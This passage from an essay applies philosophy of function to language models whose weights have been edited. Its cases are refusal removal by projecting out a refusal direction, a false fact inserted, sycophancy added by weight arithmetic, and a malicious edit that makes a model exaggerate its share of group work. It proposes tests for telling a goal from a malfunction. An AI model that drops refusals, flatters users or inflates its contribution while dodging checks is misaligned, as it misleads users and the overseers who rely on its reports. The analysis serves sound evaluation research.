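GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result that its abilities would allow. If random stacking gives a tower of 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm and it builds one of 17.4 cm, the score is 2.4/3 = 0.8.

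Testing each skill separately gave an estimate of R*. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors, so measuring a block several times gave a better estimate of its height. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to build a tower than when it only had to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, then measured each only once. Another task tested persistence directly: the tower fell down partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up.

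Most of the models tested were not fully goal-directed. All of them date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method is still useful because it distinguishes what a model can't do from what it can do but doesn't.

Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness covers only the goal stated in the prompt, and an edited disposition isn't in the prompt. But they point out that goals from fine-tuning, such as keeping answers short, could compete with the stated one. A tester could use this competition to look for an edited goal. Suppose the edited model has to find the cheapest way to make a trip, and flying is cheapest. If it recommends the train, even though it can add up fares and compare them correctly when that is the whole task, another goal may be competing with the instruction. The edit might instead have damaged its ability to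 combine skills. To help distinguish these explanations, the tester could add a matching set of trips on which the train is cheapest. Damage should lower the score on both sets, while a preference for trains should lower it only on the trips where flying is cheapest.

### Finding goals too easily

Critics complain that structural accounts find functions and goals almost everywhere. According to The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions*, the causal-role account gives the heart the function of generating pressure waves simply because the heart does this. A selection account does not, since selection never favoured hearts for generating them. Similarly, if the pusher's edit makes replies longer, the altered weights contribute to the model's capacity to use up people's time. A defender of Cummins can reply that investigators should start from capacities worth explaining, but then a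 part's function depends partly on what interests the investigators.

The standard counterexample to the cybernetic view is a marble in a bowl, which reaches the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a nudge. Nagel answered that in a goal-directed system, the part that makes corrections must be able to vary independently of what it corrects for. The marble fails this test because its position in the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back, whereas someone could disconnect a thermostat from the heater while the room stayed cold. Some philosophers think the test is still too permissive because it counts thermostats as goal-directed.

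A graded measure can give weak cases a low score instead of ruling them in or out. In one set of mazes, Arghal and colleagues gave their model two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If we treat this as a single choice between two routes, the model's goal-directedness towards the key is 0.061 nats, which seems a fair score for a slight attraction. But deciding whether an edited model has a goal still requires a threshold, which the formula doesn't provide.

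Representationalism is the strictest of these accounts because it requires a particular kind of internal state. It risks missing goals that today's tools can't detect. Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable direction for giving in to a challenge, yet their models clearly gave in. If the basis of a goal were as hard to find, a representationalist might wrongly deny that the goal existed.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They criticise the assumptions behind behavioural tests and argue that looking inside a model doesn't settle what counts as goal-directed either. They are right that the tester has to choose the outcomes, actions and environments. However, two laboratories that make the same choices should get the same score, just as two observers measuring a train's speed relative to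 the platform should get the same speed. Making these choices after seeing the results is a bigger problem, because some utility function will fit almost any behaviour. Testers can avoid this by naming the outcome in advance.

### Garson's argument that history is unavoidable

Garson argues in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* (2019) that the main structural theories of function tacitly rely on history. He holds that a theory should distinguish functions from accidents, so that noses are for breathing and not for holding up glasses, and that it should allow for malfunction. A theory that counted every effect as a function could avoid history, but it would not distinguish functions from accidents.

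Garson reads Boorse as defining a part's function as its typical contribution to survival and reproduction. On this definition, a disease that spread to nearly everyone would become typical and stop being a disease. Boorse avoids this by measuring what is typical over a long period, perhaps thousands of years. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter instead hold that a trait has a function if it would tend to help the organism in its natural habitat. They accept that a sudden change doesn't immediately alter the natural habitat, so a polar bear's remains icy for some time after the ice melts. Garson thinks that only the species' past could make this so.

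Cummins's account has the most trouble with malfunction, as the heart with the hole showed. His followers usually reply that a part malfunctions when it can't do what other parts of its type do. Garson answers that, by this standard, no heart would be malfunctioning if every heart stopped at once, unless the comparison included past hearts.

This problem arises in practice with edited models. When an edit removes refusal, the components it disables count as faulty compared with the same components in the original model, but normal compared with those in other copies of the edited model. If they are compared with all copies of both versions, the verdict could change as people download more of one or the other. Comparing the components with what they did before the edit gives a stable answer, but one that depends on the model's history.

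Some structuralists let people's wishes set the standard instead. Garson objects that he would like his hands to have retractable claws, but his hands aren't malfunctioning because they lack them. A failure has to disappoint a reasonable expectation, and he thinks such expectations rest on how hands have usually worked. Tying expectations to past performance is less convincing for artifacts. If a developer states in the documentation that a new model refuses certain requests and it never has, the model is faulty from the first day, even though no earlier copy ever worked. The expectation rests on the developer's statement rather than a track record. But this appeals to the developer's intentions, and the statement is also in the past.

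A structuralist can reject Garson's conditions. Cummins was willing to give up the idea of malfunction in nature, and Paul Davies, who developed a similar theory, held that natural traits can fail to meet our expectations but can't malfunction. On this view, the components that no longer produce refusals have lost a function and fail to meet the developer's expectations, but they aren't malfunctioning. Boorse's defenders can reply that he uses the past to define what is normal, not what a function is. Normal height also depends on many people's measurements over time, but that doesn't make height a historical property. This reply keeps history out of the definition of function, but anyone deciding whether an edited part is malfunctioning still needs to know what is normal for it.

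Garson's argument is about functions, so it leaves structural accounts of goals largely unaffected. A tester can find out whether the tracker returns to trains after interruptions without asking where the habit came from. If the tracker does have the goal of bringing up trains, that goal provides a standard for success, but not for malfunction. If a user leaves before the tracker has brought up trains, it has failed to reach its goal even though every part is working properly.

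## Deciding between goal and malfunction in real cases

A system can miss its goal even when all its parts work, or reach it despite a broken part. Judging a real edit therefore means asking separately whether the new disposition directs the model's behaviour towards an outcome and whether anything in the model is failing to do what it is supposed to do. Malfunction is harder to establish, because measuring the model doesn't establish what the model or its parts are supposed to do.

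### Where a standard could come from

An engineer can measure that a component writes nothing to the refusal direction. That is a fault if the model is supposed to refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't matter in a model that only captions weather maps.

Structural accounts can use only such measurements. If a component is judged against others of its type, the verdict depends on which copies are counted. Another structural option bases the standard on what a system needs to keep itself going. A weak heart falls short by this standard because it endangers the body that sustains it. But a model's weights remain intact when the model answers badly. A company may withdraw a bad model, but then the standard comes from what the company wants.

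Paul Davies argued in 2000 that selection history only seems to do better at explaining how a heart that can't pump can still have the function of pumping. His argument depends on which items belong to the kind that selection gave a function. On soot-darkened trees, birds overlooked dark moths more often than pale ones, so dark wings spread. If the kind with the function of camouflage is dark wings, a pale moth's wings don't belong to it and aren't failing at anything. If the kind is wings of any colour, pale wings have the function of hiding moths on dark trees, although selection worked against them. Likewise, if selection gave a function only to hearts that can pump, a heart that can't pump has no function to fail at.

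The argument is weaker for parts that once worked. A defender of selected functions has to accept that the successful ancestors could do the job, but need not accept that a part stops belonging to the kind as soon as it loses the ability. Refusal removal is such a case, because the edited components wrote to the refusal direction before the edit.

Parts that never worked are harder to judge. Suppose someone compresses a safety-trained model so crudely that one component in the copy never contributes to a refusal. A defender can reply that a part belongs to a kind because of its descent and rough similarity to other members, not its abilities. In people with Holt-Oram syndrome, a mutation in one gene often leaves a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. The organ still develops in nearly the same way as hearts that pump well, and it is clearly a heart. The compressed component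 also sits in the same place as the original, and its weights are derived from the original's.

This reply requires a part to survive the change. In a matrix with 4,096 output directions of similar strength, projecting out one direction changes the matrix by 1/√4,096, or 1.6%, of its overall size, so the part is clearly still there. Overwriting the matrix with zeros removes the part, and a missing part isn't malfunctioning, just as a person without an appendix doesn't have a malfunctioning appendix. No sharp line separates these cases, so anyone who says that an edited component is malfunctioning should also say how much of it is left.

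### Failing to work and working with unwanted effects

Engineers usually judge malfunction against a specification. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, distinguish two ways an artifact can fall short of one. An artifact dysfunctions if it is less reliable or effective than people can justifiably expect for its type, like a starter motor with a few missing teeth that sometimes fails to start the engine. It misfunctions if it can do its job but also has unwanted, avoidable effects, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the user.

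Floridi and colleagues treat safety as a constraint on how the camera does its job, not as part of its function. If its function were to take pictures without burning anyone, the overheating would be a dysfunction too, but they argue that a function defined this way would have to include an endless list of harms to avoid.

An unwanted side effect of an edit is a misfunction only if it is avoidable. An oven that scorches the floor misfunctions because other ovens don't do this. Exhaust fumes are also unwanted, but a petrol car doesn't misfunction by producing them as long as no comparable car can avoid them. The optimism that Fafuła measured after refusal removal looks like a misfunction, but both of his edited models came from the same publisher, so other methods might not have this effect. The optimism would be a fault in these edits if another method removed refusals without adding it,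 but not if every method added it.

Floridi and colleagues also argue that a copy of a program can't dysfunction. Suppose a programmer means to multiply x by y but writes x + y. Every copy then adds, exactly as written, so no copy is worse than the others and the fault lies in the design. If one copy behaves differently, they blame the hardware. In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2020) likewise sorts supposed computing errors into hardware problems and programming errors, and denies that any other kind exists.

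An edited network multiplies and adds as accurately as it did before, but whether it malfunctions depends on what type of thing it is. If the type is this exact list of weights, all copies behave alike and none malfunctions. If the type is the developer's model, the edited file is an altered copy that refuses less reliably than people expect of that model, so it malfunctions. Expectations also depend on how the file is labeled, since someone who downloads a file advertised as having no refusals can't justifiably expect it to refuse.

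Tracing every fault to the design is also harder with trained models. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, argue that a trained model has no functional specification of its own because what it does emerges from its training data, so they assess the model together with the data and the training program. de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument even for ordinary software. Engineers can't find every fault in a large program, and many other people affect how it runs, so it can perform badly without a hardware failure or a design error. An edit that a stranger makes after a model's release fits this description well, since the hardware works and the developer's design hasn't changed.

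Buda and colleagues count a use of software as a miscomputation, from a practical point of view, only if the specification explicitly forbids it, so a surprising use isn't always a fault. They compare a retired man who painted pictures in Excel with a student who wrote the ILOVEYOU virus using macros, which are small programs inside documents. The software's designers had foreseen neither use, but later versions encouraged the painting and blocked the macros. By Buda and colleagues' test, an edited model that explains how to make a weapon miscomputes if the developer has explicitly forbidden that, while one that keeps mentioning trains probably doesn't.

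### A failed part in a system with a goal

An edited model can have a goal even though some of its components malfunction. The tracker steers conversations towards trains by monitoring how far they are from that topic. Suppose an editor built it by overwriting components that used to keep replies on the user's topic. Those components now fail at their old job, but the model as a whole pursues a new outcome. Its replies would be well organised, and if one way of bringing up trains were blocked, it would try another. An engineer who looked only at the failed components might instead expect erratic replies.

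Fourie describes a similar contrast in research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained model remains competent but pursues an outcome other than the one its training rewarded. In other failures, the model may act at random. Competent pursuit of the wrong outcome is therefore a sign of a goal, even if an investigator has already found a broken part in the model.

An edit can also produce a goal without a malfunction, or a malfunction without a goal. Building the tracker from idle units gives the model a goal without breaking anything, while removing refusal can break a part without adding a goal. A small constant push towards train-related words may neither add a goal nor break a part.

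### Four tests

A tester should run each of these tests on both the original and the edited model, since the original may already behave the same way.

| Test | Goal | Fixed habit | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route to the outcome | The model finds another route | It repeats the usual response or stops | It struggles, as it does with other tasks |
| Give it information that changes which actions work | It changes its actions to suit | It carries on as before | Its actions change in no useful direction |
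| Try cases unlike the editor's | The disposition appears where it serves the outcome | It appears wherever its trigger does | Errors appear in unrelated tasks |
| Repeat a task many times | Similar outcomes, often by different means | Similar responses | Usually scattered errors |

An obstacle should leave some other route open, because failure at an impossible task is not evidence about persistence. Models that write out their reasoning need trials with and without it. Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning could lead GPT-OSS-20B either to refuse or to drop a refusal, so a disposition that seems stable in quick answers may not hold when the model reasons for longer.

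A model pursuing a goal uses whatever it knows that would help bring about the outcome. So in the test of information, the model must use the relevant knowledge, not just have it. OLMo-3, for example, could tell right from wrong, but its refusals depended mainly on a narrower signal of harm.

Testing reach is easier when the outcome and the wording are varied separately. Suppose a weight edit has made a model say that it would exaggerate its part in a group project. A prompt about a job application also gives the model a chance to exaggerate, but in a differently worded situation. A question about how to divide the work in a group project uses similar words but gives no such chance. A goal of exaggerating should appear in the application, while a response tied to the words should appear in the answer about dividing the work.

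### Consistent and scattered errors

The test of repetition has a mathematical form. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same question to a model many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely single answers spread around that average. Hägele and colleagues then calculate what share of the error comes from the spread, which they call error-incoherence:

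incoherence = variance / error

The score for a set of questions is the total variance divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the errors come entirely from a steady tendency, and a score of 1 means they come entirely from scatter.

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest way to make a trip, and the right answer is the bus. Two edited models each answer ten times.

| | Bus | Train | Plane | Car | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
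|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.60 | 0.46 |

These numbers come from writing each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the rest. The right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and model A's average is (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0), so its squared bias is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. The squared distance from that average is 1.28 for each of its two bus answers and 0.08 for each of its eight train answers. The variance is the mean of those ten squared distances, 0.32. Hägele and colleagues tried this method and two others and got similar results from all three.

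Both models are right 20% of the time, but model A's errors all favour trains, while model B's look more like damage. Consistent errors alone don't establish that a model has a goal, though, because a malfunction can also be consistent, as when a clock runs ten minutes slow.

Bias also depends on which answer counts as right. If the editor wanted the model to recommend trains, model A's target is (0, 1, 0, 0). Its squared bias falls to 0.08 and its error to 0.40, while its variance stays at 0.32, so its incoherence rises from 0.20 to 0.80. The same ten answers fail consistently by the developer's standard but are mostly right, with some variation, by the editor's. A tester should do the calculation for both standards. Where a question has no right answer, a tester can still measure variance, as Hägele and colleagues did by converting open-ended answers into lists of numbers.

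Several things can distort the result:

- Ten runs are too few. A model that picks trains half the time will pick them at least eight times in ten about 5% of the time. Hägele and colleagues generally used at least 30 runs per question.
- With only two possible answers, incoherence always equals the share of right answers, so it adds nothing to accuracy. This affects yes-or-no questions about morality and predictions that a share will rise or fall.
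- Some settings remove the scatter. Huang and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable next word, so that others could reproduce the results. Under that setting a model repeats itself exactly, and every error looks perfectly consistent.
- Software can add scatter. In Fafuła's discarded pilot, five repeats of the same decision disagreed in 45% of cases, far more often than in the final study. He attributes most of the difference to a complicated prompt and to the way the pilot's models were compressed.
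- Longer reasoning goes with more scatter. When Hägele and colleagues divided the answers to each question by length, the longer half was more incoherent but about as accurate. Edited and original models therefore need comparing at similar lengths.

Averaging several answers is another check. Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. The consistent errors that remain after averaging an edited model's answers can arise because the calculation missed the editor's target or because the editor chose a bad target.

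We can't presume that an edited disposition is a malfunction just because Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of capable AI on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They didn't study weight edits, and the models they tested date from 2025. Editors also often push a model in one chosen direction, which would produce a steady error.

### Verdicts on four edits

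The table assumes that the editor wanted the change and the developer did not. The intention column contains no goals because an intended function is not the model's own goal.

| Edit | Selection history | Intention | Present structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed | Malfunction in the parts that produced refusals; no new goal | Success for the editor, malfunction for the developer | Neither; the model has lost a capacity |
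| False fact inserted | Malfunction if training kept the edited part for recalling the fact; no goal | Success if the editor wanted a new answer, often failure if the editor wanted a new belief; malfunction for the developer | Neither; at most a changed belief |
| Sycophancy added by weight arithmetic | Part of the edit has the function of producing flattery; not yet a goal | Success for the editor, malfunction for the developer | A goal if the model adapts to win approval, otherwise a habit |
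| One moral behaviour edited | A narrow function of giving the new answer; no goal | Success in the edited scenario; wider changes are a misfunction unless the editor wanted them; malfunction for the developer | Neither, on present evidence |

### Refusal removed

Selection history and present structure lead to different conclusions about refusal removal because only selection history provides a standard for the disabled parts. That standard depends on safety training having shaped those parts to produce refusals, and Reblitz-Richardson's work on OLMo-3 is evidence that it did. Before post-training, the stage that includes safety training, the closest equivalent of the refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to the final one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Over the same stage, the directions for moral content kept a similarity of about 0.76. Post-training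 therefore built most of the refusal mechanism but mainly adjusted moral knowledge that was already there.

The case for calling this a malfunction would be weaker if disabling those parts in an earlier copy of the model, saved during safety training, did not change how often it refused. Training would then probably not have preserved them for their effect on refusals. Anyone who accepts Davies's argument in full would change the entry to "neither". In a model such as Llama, which also lost some moral judgment, the malfunction may extend to the parts that support that judgment.

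On a structural account, answering harmful requests, however many, isn't enough to show that a model has the goal of causing harm. It would have to work towards harm without being asked, for example by adding dangerous details to a harmless answer, or by looking for a way round a filter after the user had lost interest.

### A false fact inserted

This edit serves as a control because it changes one of the model's beliefs, not its goals. Suppose an edited model places the Space Needle in Paris. It can use that belief to help users with opposite aims, sending a tourist who wants to see the tower to Paris and telling someone who wants to avoid the tower to stay away from Paris. If the edit had given the model a goal, its advice would favour one outcome for both users.

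A tester can check the tests themselves by running them on a model edited to hold a new fact. That model may insist on the fact when a user objects, which resembles a goal's persistence, and may mention it in many contexts, which resembles a goal's reach. If the inserted fact scores as high on a test as a supposed goal does, the test is detecting something that any successful insertion would produce. The fairest comparison uses the same editing method and a weight change of the same size for both.

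Selection history supports saying that the edited layer malfunctions only if that layer stored the original fact, and a layer can be easy to edit without having stored it. An investigator could test this by disabling that layer in the unedited model and asking where the Space Needle is. If the model still answers "Seattle", the edit probably overrides the fact from somewhere else, and the part that stores it may be working normally.

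A structuralist can accept that the model has a false belief and still deny that anything is malfunctioning, just as a traveller can read an out-of-date map correctly and end up on the wrong street. The verdict of "no goal" would change if the model began recommending Paris to people whose questions had nothing to do with the Space Needle, and kept giving them new reasons to go.

Whether an edit achieved what the editor intended depends on how much the editor wanted it to change. If the aim was only for the model to answer "Paris" after a few prompts, the edit probably succeeded. But it may have failed if the editor wanted the model to believe the inserted claim, since edited models often repeat an inserted answer even when the question negates it.

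### Sycophancy added

This edit is the most likely of the four to create a goal, because a model can please a user in many ways. Fierro and Roger found that the effects of weight arithmetic often carry over to unfamiliar situations. But a fixed habit of agreeing would carry over too, so their finding doesn't show that the edit created a goal.

Two changes to the situation would help to distinguish a goal of winning approval from a habit of praising. In the first, the user says that they respect only people who criticise their work. A model that seeks approval should become more critical, while one with a habit of praising should go on praising. In the second, the model assesses an essay for a third person and learns that the writer will never see the assessment. A model that wants the writer's approval then has no reason to flatter, because flattery can't win it. If the model flatters in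 both cases, the structural verdict is "habit". If it adapts in both, and also picks up clues about what a user wants to hear, the verdict is "goal".

Selection history can give a different answer even then. If the copies used in the arithmetic learned from examples of flattering and blunt text, training kept changes that made such text more likely, without rewarding anyone's approval. The weights from the flattering copy would then have the function of producing flattery, and they would perform it even when the flattery annoyed the user. If the developers had instead trained that copy on users' ratings, its function would more plausibly be to win approval. The training records could therefore change this entry without any new test of the model.

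The developer's verdict depends on how the flattery affects the answers. If the model tells users that their wrong sums are right, it is less reliable at its job, which Floridi and colleagues would call a dysfunction. It misfunctions if it corrects the sums but adds needless praise.

### One moral behaviour edited

In Huang and colleagues' group-project scenario, a malicious edit is meant to make the model exaggerate its own contribution. One test question is "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?" The answer is a statement about behaviour, and people don't always do what they say they would. All the experiments took place in text, without a real project or any credit to win, so they can't yet support a structural verdict of "goal".

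A better test would give several AI agents a shared task, log who did what, and ask the edited agent to summarise the contributions. If it inflates its share only when credit brings an advantage, and avoids contradicting the log where someone might check, the structural entry should change to "goal". If it uses the inserted phrase whether or not credit brings an advantage, the edit has probably tied an answer to a description.

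ROME searches for a value vector that produces the new answer, which gives that answer a short selection history. The search didn't select for the wider shift in moral answers, so that shift is a by-product. As with refusals, older parts of the model may also be malfunctioning if earlier training kept them because they produced honest answers. Testing a copy of the model from before that training would help settle this.

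If the editor wanted to change the model's behaviour in only one scenario, the wider shift is a malfunction provided it was avoidable. Huang and colleagues found that prompting the model for the same behaviour generally shifted its other answers less, which suggests the wider shift was avoidable. This evidence is limited because the prompts also changed the target behaviour less reliably.

Benevolent edits can go wrong in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal. Buda and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. They call this an error of justification, since the answer is right but the reason is wrong. Similarly, an edit that makes a model output "wrong" more often will improve its score on a test of wrongful actions. Adding permissible actions to the test would expose the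 problem.

People can disagree about the standard itself. In one of the harder scenarios, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. The dataset labels refusal as the good action, so an edit that makes the model agree counts as malicious. Someone who thinks euthanasia is permissible in this case could call the same edit a repair, and further measurement of the model would not settle the disagreement.
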